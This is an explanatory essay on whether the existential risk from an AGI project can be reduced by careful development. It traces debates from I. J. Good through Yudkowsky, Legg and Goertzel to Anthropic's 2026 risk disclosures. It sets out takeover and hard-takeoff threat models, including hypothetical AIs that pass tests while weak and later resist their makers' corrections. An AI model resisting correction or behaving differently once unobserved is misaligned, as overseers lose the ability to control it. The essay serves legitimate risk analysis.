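# Whether the Risk from an AGI Project Is Inevitable or Can Be Reduced by Careful Development

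## What an AGI project's risk consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can. An AGI project is any company, laboratory or group trying to build one. Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about how dangerous such a project is. Some hold that anyone who builds AGI without first solving the safety problem will almost certainly cause human extinction. Others expect most projects to fail or fall short, and think that careful work on early systems will teach people how to make later ones safe.

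In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, registered to sell shares to the public. Its filing has 335 pages, of which 93 list risks. One is that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The founders also told investors that they had started the company in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An investor who takes both statements seriously has to judge whether funding the company increases the danger or reduces it.

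Researchers face the same problem when they choose an employer. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. According to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Coxon considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but believed that no company could responsibly build an AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, although the two men agreed about the stakes and largely about the company's sincerity.

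A regulator has to decide whether to supervise such a project or stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US House of Representatives in 2026, would allow Congress to switch off models that threaten the public. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, which makes sense only if developers can make good use of the results.

### The basic terms

Researchers define AGI differently. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) requires performance at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including ones new to the system. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten mental abilities worth 10 percent each. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent, and both got zero for storing new long-term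 memories. The scores are dated, since OpenAI has moved on to GPT-6 Astra, but the exercise shows how much a project's "success" depends on the definition of AGI.

Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses his own term, "powerful AI", which falls somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and has all the interfaces available to a person working remotely.

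An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Sotala and Yampolskiy call a risk catastrophic if it might cause ten million deaths, but humanity could still recover from a disaster of that size, so a catastrophic risk need not be existential. Much of the present worry is about loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), following the 2026 AI Safety Report, defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". If people can regain control, the loss may be catastrophic without being existential.

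Friendly AI is the older name for a powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the central figure of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), coined the term. The current term is alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. An aligned system is not necessarily friendly, because its owner may intend to kill people.

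A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence that is too fast for people to correct mistakes during it. Writers disagree about how fast that is. Sotala and Yampolskiy count anything up to a few years, while earlier writers meant months. In a soft takeoff, people can keep working with the systems and adjusting them throughout the rise. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a takeoff may be soft for, say, ten years and then turn hard after a hardware breakthrough, by which time people have become less cautious.

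### Chance of success and chance of disaster

Let p be the chance that a project succeeds in building AGI, and q the chance that disaster follows if it does. Precautions may change q, so it is better written q(c), where c stands for the care the project takes: testing, security, safety research, willingness to stop. The project's direct risk is then

p × q(c)

and q(c) alone is its conditional risk, the chance of disaster given success.

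The multiplication does not assume that success and disaster are independent, because q already takes success as given. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about a similar product of probabilities, and describes it as an accounting identity rather than an estimate of risk. The formula helps clarify what people are claiming, though it cannot show how dangerous a project is. Hubinger's 10 percent, for instance, covers a decade and already factors in the chance that superintelligence arrives in that decade. If he put that chance at 50 percent, his figure would imply a 20 percent risk given arrival. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), multiplied the probabilities of a longer chain of conditional steps and in one version reached about 5 percent by 2070.

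OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that an AI can become very dangerous without matching every human ability, so long as it surpasses enough of them. A project might then miss AGI and still do terrible damage, a risk that p × q(c) leaves out. The simplest fix is to define "success" as reaching whatever level of ability makes a disaster possible. Care also takes time and computing power, so p probably depends on c as well. A laboratory that gives half its computers to safety research may reach that level later, or not at all.

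Developing carefully is different from developing slowly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a leading AI laboratory, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between two sources of danger. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger AI model whose properties nobody yet knows, while state hazard accumulates each month that an AI model is in operation. A laboratory that takes twice as long to make the same advance faces the same step hazard but more state hazard. In Gan's model, delay helps only if the laboratory uses the extra time to learn how to make its systems safer.

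The idea that care affects q at all is an assumption, though a common one. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century, which already allows for a serious human effort to reduce the danger. According to the paper, the risk would probably be far higher with no effort to align AI. This is only an informed judgement, since nobody has observed the same AGI project carried out with different amounts of care.

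### What a project does to everyone else

A project also changes the risk from other projects. Sotala and Yampolskiy call it a "frequently forgotten point" that making some AGIs safe is not enough if others are free to do harm. Knowledge spreads between groups through publications and through staff who change jobs. Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The knowledge that spreads may help others build stronger systems or make them safer, and often the same work does some of each.

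Pressure on rivals is harder to trace, but it is easy to find in companies' statements. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. It argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry and make the industry less safe overall. The existence of other projects led Anthropic to promise less care, and Anthropic's own progress presumably has a similar effect on its competitors.

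An example with invented numbers shows how large these indirect effects can be. Suppose a project has a 5 percent chance of reaching AGI first. Its success would carry a 60 percent chance of disaster if it is careless and a 20 percent chance if it is careful. There is a 40 percent chance that another group reaches AGI first, and all the other groups are careless. Suppose also that nobody would take the project's place if it did not exist.

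| Case | Direct risk | Risk from other groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 0 | 40% × 60% = 24% | 24% |
| Careless project | 5% × 60% = 3% | 24% | 27% |
| Careful project | 5% × 20% = 1% | 24% | 25% |
| Careful project; its technical advances raise the others' chance of success to 44% | 1% | 44% × 60% = 26.4% | 27.4% |
| The same, but its safety methods also cut the others' chance of disaster to 50% | 1% | 44% × 50% = 22% | 23% |

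Careful development cuts the project's direct risk by two thirds. If its technical advances leak, however, the total risk is slightly higher than with a careless project that kept its results secret. If its safety methods spread too, the total risk falls below what it would have been with no project. This ranking depends on the numbers, and for a reader who thinks careless rivals would ignore the safety methods, only the first four rows apply.

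### Where each argument acts

The argument from difficulty is that a project is not very dangerous because AGI is so hard to build that the project will probably fail or fall short. This is a reason to think that p, the probability of success, is low. A person can accept it and still believe that q, the probability of disaster given success, is close to 1, because the argument doesn't show that a successful project would be safe. Precautions, such as a security team that stops a model from being stolen or a test that catches a dangerous tendency before release, lower q without changing how hard AGI is to build.

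Learning by building, the claim that work on early AI systems yields the knowledge needed to make later ones safe, is more complicated because it affects both p and q. Gan treats safety knowledge as cumulative, so what a laboratory learns now also protects later, stronger models and lowers q for each of them. But building early systems also teaches people how to build more capable ones, which may raise p for the project and for anyone who can copy it. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan notes nobody has measured.

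Theory first is the position that nobody should build AGI until there is a worked-out theory of how to make it safe. Its defenders expect q to stay high for any project without such a theory, however diligent its staff. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell raised a doubt about this in a 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky thought there was a good chance that people would develop new tools for thinking about intelligence before AGI arrived, and that these would make safety work done with the tools of 2011 moot. If so, early theory would do little to lower q, even if the world eventually needed a theory.

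### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call disaster inevitable may mean that it will come whatever anyone does. This is fatalism, and it requires believing both that somebody is bound to build AGI and that disaster is bound to follow. Many people believe the first but not the second. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher and critic of the Singularity Institute, described technologies like AGI as "near-inevitable" in a 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), but he was referring to their arrival and thought the outcome was open.

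A more common meaning is that disaster is nearly certain if a project succeeds. Goertzel, who opposed this view, described it as the claim that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI is "highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race". This means q is close to 1, but the direct risk can still be small. A project with a 1 percent chance of success, and a 95 percent chance of disaster if it succeeds, carries a direct risk of just under 1 percent. An outsider and the project's critics could agree on these numbers and still disagree about whether to call the project nearly harmless or suicidal.

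"Inevitable" can also mean that no amount of care changes the odds, so q(c) has the same value for every c. That value need not be high. Somebody could believe that AGI carries a fixed 10 percent chance of disaster because of facts about minds or physics that no laboratory can influence. That person would think precautions were useless even though disaster was unlikely.

Most of the dispute is about how high q is and whether care can lower it; few of the participants are fatalists. The theory-first camp thought that q would stay near 1 across all ordinary degrees of caution and fall only once somebody had the theory, so they could put q near 1 for every existing project without believing that care does nothing. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky described realizing that he was "not being graded on a curve" and that a project could be the best available and still get everyone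 killed. On this view, c has to pass a fixed threshold, and being more careful than one's rivals does not by itself lower the risk. Those who favour learning by building instead expect each increase in care to reduce the risk somewhat.

The difference matters to a regulator choosing between a kill switch and a testing programme. If q falls gradually as developers take more care, inspection and stricter standards save lives in expectation even when they are imperfect. If q stays near 1 until a theory exists, the same measures change almost nothing, and the regulator would do better to keep p low until then.

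## 1965–2009: Why some researchers put safety theory before building

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

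Good expected the machine itself to tell people how to control it. But its advice would be useful only if it was already safe enough to answer honestly, since a machine with other aims could recommend a flawed method. People would therefore have to make the first such machine safe without superhuman help. Good did not explain how to make it docile. He guessed that it would contain a vast artificial neural network, that people would teach it through positive and negative reinforcement, much as they teach a child, and that its designers would get the details right by successive approximation. In a 1959 lecture at IBM, he had said that the outcome could be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

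Good's paper nevertheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He estimated the machine's value at perhaps a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he conceded that "the sign is uncertain". By 1998 he had changed his mind. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, James Barrat quotes a biographical note in which Good suspected that the word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

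### Yudkowsky's plan to build quickly

Eliezer Yudkowsky began with the same hope as the younger Good. In a 1999 message to the Extropians, a mailing list for technological optimists, he gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival. He feared a war fought with nanotechnology, machines engineered at the molecular scale, which he expected before 2015 and possibly as early as 2003. He thought 2020 was a realistic date for an AI that could improve itself beyond human level, which would be too late. His most optimistic date for his own project was 2006, so he was in a hurry.

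The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, adopted a similar timetable. It predicted on its website that an AI beyond human level would arrive between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, and assured readers that an AI of its design would be friendly. In 2002, Nick Bostrom made a more guarded case for speed, arguing that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point and that getting it early would help against other dangers, including nanotechnology.

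This case for haste depends on how safe a hastily built AI would be. If humanity has a 30 percent chance of survival without AI, launching an AI improves the odds only if its own chance of causing disaster is below 70 percent. Yudkowsky addressed this problem at length in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), which proposed safety features for the programmers to add as the system grew. For instance, before an AI became able to resist changes to its goals, the paper required it to have a goal system that treated those goals as approximations open to correction. He still planned to build an AI and make it safe along the way.

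### The reversal of 2002

In late 2002 Yudkowsky went back to the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he recalls that he already had careful arguments for accepting the risk of a fundamental mistake. He now rejected the way he had estimated that risk. People who do not understand how a design produces its behaviour cannot work out how much harm their ignorance will do, so they are likely to underestimate the risk.

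Other researchers told him they did not know that their designs would fail. He thought this was like defending a lottery ticket by saying that nobody could be sure it would lose. He believed that only a tiny fraction of possible designs would be safe, so builders had to show that theirs was one of them. He decided not to write code until he knew it was safe to proceed. This lowered his standing among AGI researchers, who respected people who had code or at least planned to write some once they had funding. They did not know how to regard someone who intended to build AGI, admitted that he could not yet do it, and was working on the missing part.

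Yudkowsky's argument that the best available project could still kill everyone came from the same experience. If four projects each have a conditional risk of 99 percent and a fifth has one of 95 percent, the fifth's lower risk matters only if one of the others will otherwise succeed. He suspected that researchers were quick to assume one would because losing to a competitor felt real to them and causing human extinction did not, though he admitted that it was unsafe to guess what other people were thinking.

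The logic is sound, but there is little evidence for the 95 percent figure. Nobody built the 1997 designs, so nobody saw them fail. Yudkowsky's history shows that a clever and confident designer can be badly wrong about safety for years, but not how many other designs would be fatal. It also doesn't help a project decide what to do if it has good reason to think a worse project is about to succeed.

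### Choosing the wrong goal and missing the right one

Yudkowsky gave the technical reasons for his caution in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 for a book published in 2008. He held that builders who do not know how to make an AI friendly are in no immediate danger as long as they recognize this, but that they are in danger when they wrongly believe they have succeeded. He described two ways they could make this mistake.

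In a philosophical failure, the builders choose the wrong goal, so even a system that works as planned helps nobody. Yudkowsky's example is a group of idealists who program an AI to bring about communism because they expect it to make people happier. They may be wrong, but if communism itself is the AI's goal, the AI has no reason to abandon it when it discovers that people are miserable. The programmers should have given the AI the end they cared about and let it learn which means would serve that end.

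In a technical failure, the system does not work the way its builders think it does. Yudkowsky took his example from a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then build the result into more intelligent machines as what they valued. Yudkowsky pointed out that a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also respond to a tiny drawing of a smile. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by doing useful things for people, so it behaves well in every test. Once it is powerful enough, it can fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. By then it is also smarter than its programmers, who can no longer change it without its consent.

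This is an argument against relying on tests. The same code produces good behaviour during development and a catastrophe afterwards, though only the AI's abilities have changed. A tester would need some understanding of the goal system to know that the good results would not last.

Hibbard disagreed, writing in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with one specific algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. In their correspondence he also objected that the story combined a brilliant machine with an absurdly stupid component for recognizing people. Yudkowsky's chapter has an answer to this objection, which is that an AI's code determines what it wants. The AI does not check its goals against its makers' intentions, so it could know that they meant happy people and still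 have no motive to care. This argument shows that intelligence alone would not make an AI adopt the goals its makers intended, but it does not show that training would usually produce different ones. Hibbard had by then proposed a newer design in which people's expressions of agreement would correct the part that recognizes happiness. Neither man could test the point on a system nearly as capable as the ones they were arguing about.

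Yudkowsky thought the two failures were hard to separate, because people often need deep technical understanding to work out what they want. He blamed even the communist AI on a lack of technical knowledge, since a programmer who thought in terms of decision theory would not have confused means with ends. If he was right, a project could not have philosophers choose the goal and leave the engineering to others.

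### Why he did not expect time for corrections

A flawed goal system is less dangerous if people can repair it after the flaw shows. Yudkowsky doubted that they would have time, and he explained why with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others, and k is the average number of further splittings that each one causes. Yudkowsky applied the same idea to an AI that improves itself. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 more on average, the expected total is

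1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k) ≈ 1,667

and then the process dies out. If each leads to 1.0006 more, the expected total has no limit. A change of about a tenth of a percent separates a modest gain from an explosion, so steady work by the programmers could produce a sudden leap.

The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that k is constant, and nobody had measured k for an AI. Yudkowsky gave three reasons for assuming that large jumps were possible: it was the conservative assumption, it discouraged people from building AI they did not understand, and he thought such jumps were probable. Only the third is a prediction. The reactor example supports both working out the theory first and testing cautiously. Fermi calculated beforehand that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers, but he also pulled out the last control rod a little at a time and took measurements as he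 went.

Yudkowsky had another reason to start on the theory early. With faster computers, people can try more things by brute force, so they need less understanding to build an AI. He saw no reason why faster computers would help to make the AI friendly. In the earlier formula, p would rise with the hardware while q stayed the same. He could accept a failure to build AI at all, but he wanted to rule out building one that wasn't friendly.

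### What the theory would have to provide

Yudkowsky wanted researchers to design a particular AI whose behaviour they could predict, because predicting the behaviour of every possible AI is mathematically impossible. Civil engineers likewise design a particular bridge to carry a 30-ton lorry, with a safety margin, although they cannot say whether an arbitrary heap of steel would carry it. His closest model was computer chip design. When engineers cannot repair a chip after selling it, they prove its design correct. A person chooses the intermediate steps of the proof, a program fills in the details, and a simple checker verifies every line. He hoped that an AI could check changes to its own code with similar rigour, so that its goals would survive a very large number of revisions.

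In the comments under the "Folly" post, Samantha Atkins asked whether Yudkowsky really expected to be 100 percent certain that a design would not destroy humanity. He did not, but he wanted a precise definition of friendliness and a mathematical proof that the AI would start out friendly if its hardware worked correctly. He also wanted a theory of how the AI would reason about changing itself, including what it would try to prove before each change. He wrote that he could imagine attempting this and surviving, but could not imagine surviving an attempt at anything less.

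A proof would guard against many technical failures, but it could not show that the precise statement was the right one. The institute also meant to build the AI itself once it had the theory, which raises questions that no proof addresses. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, which looks back at that plan, warns that any such project would probably work from its own theory of ethics, would put key staff in a position to seize enormous power, and would expose the world to a danger that most people did not want.

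### Legg's objection

The best early challenge to this programme came from Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind. Commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* in 2008, he summarized Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI. He expected people who worked on friendliness without a concrete AGI design to miss important things. He also expected somebody else to build a powerful AGI before the solution was ready.

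Legg proposed instead to maximize the safety of the first powerful AGI, since that was the one likely to matter. Most of the AI researchers he had talked to thought that worrying about AGI safety was nuts. If someone was going to switch on a superintelligent machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety.

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there was no point in hurrying towards a bad outcome. If the aim is an AGI that its makers know to be friendly, a project that leaves out friendliness is not pursuing that aim, so its speed is not an advantage in itself. But Legg was proposing to do as much safety work as time allowed, so Nesov had to argue that partial work was nearly worthless.

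Nesov compared last-minute safety work to finding a few more bits of a key. Someone who knows 100 bits of a 150-bit key and finds ten more is still missing 40. The number of possible keys falls from 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion, to 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, so a single guess is 1,024 times as likely to be right but will still almost certainly be wrong. He thought safety was like this because human morality is complicated, and an AI that missed any important part of it would fail altogether.

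Nesov nevertheless agreed that people should launch a design if they knew it had a 1 percent chance of being friendly and disaster was 99.9 percent certain if they didn't, so he and Legg would do the same thing given those numbers. They disagreed about whether late safety work on a poorly understood design gives something like one chance in a hundred or one in a trillion, and neither could measure it. The analogy also assumes a single guess. A codebreaker with a fast computer can try a trillion keys, and the ten extra bits would help a great deal. If AGI builders can survive some of their failures and try again, partial safety work is worth much more than Nesov allowed.

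Yudkowsky responded to the complaint about concrete designs by telling Legg that friendliness was not a separate module that someone could attach to a finished AGI: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." In his view, research on friendliness was therefore AGI research, restricted to designs that would remain stable. Safety theorists might still overlook problems that appear only in a running system. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant who favoured technical work on Friendly AI expected some insights to come only from trying to build the systems.

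The reply also made Legg's point about time harder to answer. Legg noted that Yudkowsky's small group was attempting a harder version of the problem than everyone else, with fewer of the available methods, and was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky answered, correctly, that the difficulty of the problem did not depend on how much time anyone had, but his group still needed a plan if it expected others to finish first.

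Yudkowsky hoped that careless rivals would not get far. Another commenter, writing as Yvain, had asked at what point going ahead at full speed would offer better odds than doing more friendliness research. Yudkowsky replied that people above a certain level of intelligence would not try to build AGI without a precise theory, and that anyone near that level would soon see the danger and stop, as he had. He admitted that he was generalizing from one case, and the prediction has not held up well. Evan Hubinger, for example, takes the danger seriously and has stayed at Anthropic. A later commenter on the post had anticipated this, objecting that intelligent people may accept risks to others and that institutions can push them to do so.

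### When worse rivals are a good excuse

In the same thread, Phil Goetz compared the case for Friendly AI to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough stake outweighs any probability, however small. Carl Shulman, who later helped build a formal model of AI races, replied that the probability did matter. If the danger from AI were low enough, the money would do more good against asteroids, where the risk is fairly measurable and spending clearly reduces it. Shulman added that it was "not wrong" to cut precautions to beat a more reckless competitor, but that the argument failed when people used it in a biased way.

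An example with invented figures illustrates the bias. A careful project has a 20 percent chance of beating its only rival, and its AGI would carry a 30 percent chance of disaster. Cutting precautions would raise the project's chance of winning to 50 percent, but would also raise the chance of disaster if it wins to 40 percent.

| Chance of disaster if the rival wins | Total risk with full precautions | Total risk with fewer precautions |
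|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% × 30% + 80% × 90% = 78% | 50% × 40% + 50% × 90% = 65% |
| 40% | 20% × 30% + 80% × 40% = 38% | 50% × 40% + 50% × 40% = 40% |

Cutting precautions to get ahead of a rival lowers the total risk substantially if the rival is reckless, but raises it if the rival is only somewhat less careful than the project. The people who estimate the rival's risk are usually the ones who want to go faster, so they have a strong incentive to estimate high. Shulman's remark means that Yudkowsky could not dismiss every appeal to rivals, but it provides no way to tell whether an estimate is honest.

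Ben Goertzel, who was building his own AGI system, took a milder view than either side. He was glad that some people worked on theory and others on code, though he doubted that theory alone would produce the big breakthroughs. He wrote that if a practical project made one, people who had thought deeply about Friendly AI would be well placed to guide its next steps. Nesov could accept a version of this in which the theorists persuaded the leading project to let them work on friendliness before it launched anything. But he thought such a project would have dropped out of the race, because it would have to wait for the theorists to finish.

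## 2010–2012: Goertzel's case against near-certain disaster

By 2010 Goertzel was less relaxed about the theorists, because their supporters had started telling him his work would kill everyone. He had once been close to the Singularity Institute. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, paid to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. He took the title of Director of Research at the institute, but OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The institute dropped OpenCog after a change of leadership, and Goertzel gave up the title but remained an adviser.

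On 10 October 2010 Goertzel wrote on his blog that he believed he had a recipe for a human-level thinking machine. He wanted to begin with an "AGI toddler", a system with a robotic or virtual body that people could teach and study. He thought a team of 33 could probably build it in five years for $25 million. Readers influenced by the Singularity Institute filled the comments. Several hoped OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody, and one told him that going ahead without being 100 percent sure it was safe meant "committing the Holocaust". He replied on 29 October with an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

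Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who succeeds in building advanced AGI is highly likely to end the human race. A longer version in the essay exempts projects that have a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" or something close to it. Nobody had such a design in 2010, so both versions applied to the same projects.

Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he disputed that this was "highly likely". He noted that the economist Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil all knew the institute's views and did not accept this one. Someone who rejects near-certainty can still worry a great deal. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a November 2010 discussion on LessWrong, the forum where many of the institute's supporters wrote, one participant recalled that Bostrom put the existential risk at about 20 percent if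 people developed AI by 2100.

### The four premises

Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he assembled one from what he had heard and read:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may quickly diverge into something with little respect for them.
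3. Once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably friendly design, a hard takeoff is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe and a reluctance to crush other beings. His better objection was that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and he had put this to Anna Salamon of the institute when she lectured to his class at Rutgers University that year. He wanted to give an AGI a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, raise it with care and bring it into society, and the odds for a random mind have very little bearing on that plan.

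Kaj Sotala, who worked for the institute, conceded the point in a 2012 draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, but tried to show that Goertzel's carefully raised AGI would still probably be unfriendly. He argued that people cannot fully define the concepts they use, and that their behaviour is consistent with many versions of each one. A machine without human habits of learning would probably settle on a different version, and nobody could find the difference by reading its code. Sotala thought that an AGI that got nearly everything right but had a different concept of time might destroy humanity.

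Sotala's argument improves on the one about random minds because it addresses a plan that somebody had. But people also differ slightly in their concepts, and they usually manage to live together. The small differences Sotala describes become fatal only if the AGI is powerful enough to act on them without anyone correcting it, so his argument still depends on something like a hard takeoff.

Goertzel disputed the claim that human value is fragile, arguing that it has changed throughout history, already takes many forms and seems fairly robust. But all those forms arose in human brains, so they are weak evidence about what a machine would learn. A reader in the LessWrong thread *Ben Goertzel* (2010) also thought he had misstated the worry. The reader thought the main difficulty was getting roughly human values into a machine at all, and feared that programmers would underestimate it and settle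 for "hacky" solutions.

Goertzel did not know how to estimate the odds of a hard takeoff. He thought one was very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. In the November discussion, he said he strongly suspected that a hard takeoff was extremely likely once an AGI was as good as a smart computer scientist, unless its makers had given it goals that worked against one. He and the institute therefore disagreed more about how much people could learn before a takeoff than about the takeoff itself.

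Goertzel had no strong sense of the probabilities of different outcomes for a takeoff without a proof. He thought they would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would identify by experimenting with early systems.

Goertzel accepted that the argument makes sense if its premises are true, but the premises as he worded them don't support so strong a conclusion. The claims about random minds and fragile values are reasons to expect a takeoff to end badly, so they should not be multiplied in as separate steps. That leaves the chance of a hard takeoff, the chance of disaster if one happens, and the chance of disaster if it doesn't. The figures below are invented.

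| Chance of a hard takeoff | Disaster after a hard takeoff | Disaster without one | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 10% | 91% |
| 60% | 95% | 10% | 61% |
| 60% | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 60% | 95% | 80% | 89% |

If a hard takeoff is only "fairly likely", disaster can't be highly likely unless slower development would usually end badly too, and none of the four premises covers slower development. A defender of the Scary Idea therefore has to show that a hard takeoff is more likely than that or make a separate argument about gradual takeoffs. Someone who accepts Goertzel's doubts might still estimate a 34 percent chance of disaster, a risk few people would tolerate in any other technology.

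### Whether anyone could prove an AGI safe

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could produce the proof the institute wanted. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, and somebody has to judge whether those are reasonable. The proof would describe an idealized computer, while a real computer depends on physical laws that scientists may later revise. It also could not rule out aliens who were waiting to eat humanity until it reached an IQ of 333, a possibility he considered hardly more outlandish than the Scary Idea.

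Yudkowsky already accepted that his proof would depend on assumptions about the hardware, but Goertzel's point about defining safety is harder to answer. The proof would show that an AGI with a certain architecture achieves some goal G, so somebody would have to define G precisely. Goertzel thought that people understand their values mostly through practice and empathy, and could best pass them on by interacting with the AGI, which makes safety hard to guarantee. Yudkowsky had suggested Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Goertzel called it a great science-fiction idea and incredibly infeasible, and admitted that his own alternative came with no guarantee either.

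Even a precise goal might not be enough. Goertzel had sketched GOLEM, a design for an AGI that might keep its original goals while repeatedly rewriting itself. He considered it closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the institute had made public, but it would need far too much computing power to run. He suspected that any highly intelligent system on affordable hardware would be unpredictable to some degree. This was a conjecture, since the impracticality of one design does not show that every provably friendly design would be impractical. Fourteen years later, in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Goertzel was still looking for a formal but practical way to keep such a system's goals stable or moderate how they change.

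Goertzel's doubts about proving AGI safe do not by themselves weaken the Scary Idea. If AGI is fatal without a proof of safety and no such proof is possible, nobody should ever build AGI. He also had to argue that an unproven system could be safe enough, and that argument relied on experiments nobody had yet done.

Some LessWrong readers looked for a middle position. One, in the *Ben Goertzel* thread, did not think a complete proof was feasible, because nobody had proved anything nearly so complex, but still wanted researchers to move in that direction rather than publish everything and take no precautions. Another suggested confining a few dozen AGIs with IQs of 180 to 220 to a box and having them design a friendly successor and write the proof for people to check. A third asked how anyone would limit the AGIs' IQs. Another reader shared Legg's worry that a less careful project would finish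 first.

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a later LessWrong post, argued numerically for preferring a 40 percent chance of achieving a design that was 40 percent safe over a 10 percent chance of achieving complete safety. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 16 percent chance of a good outcome for the first option and 10 percent for the second. The comparison assumes that an imperfect design can turn out well 40 percent of the time, which Nesov meant to deny with his analogy of the incomplete key.

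### Counting the lives on both sides

Goertzel argued that refusing to build AGI would also lead to deaths, because people were dying every day of diseases that an advanced AGI could help to cure. Other dangerous technologies were developing anyway, and he suspected that unaided human minds could not manage them. He answered the Holocaust comment by suggesting that anyone who avoided building beneficial AGI because of speculative fears was "killing my grandma".

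One participant in *What I would like the SIAI to publish* thought Goertzel had misunderstood the institute. The participant argued that disaster was possible rather than almost certain, and that good engineers assume the worst and design for it. This is a sensible reason for precautions, but it replaces the claim Goertzel was attacking with a weaker one. By Goertzel's account, Salamon had done the same in his class, moving from "almost sure" to a non-zero risk and the advice that it was better to be safe than sorry.

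The same participant defended the Holocaust comparison with a calculation. A project with a 99.9 percent chance of success still has a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone. With 6.5 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of

0.001 × 6.5 billion = 6.5 million lives.

Another participant answered that multiplication "works both ways". If the same launch also had a 0.2 percent chance of saving the whole of humanity, it would save 13 million lives in expectation, and refusing to launch would be the greater crime. A third pointed out that this argument fails if the builders could improve the odds by doing more work and launching later.

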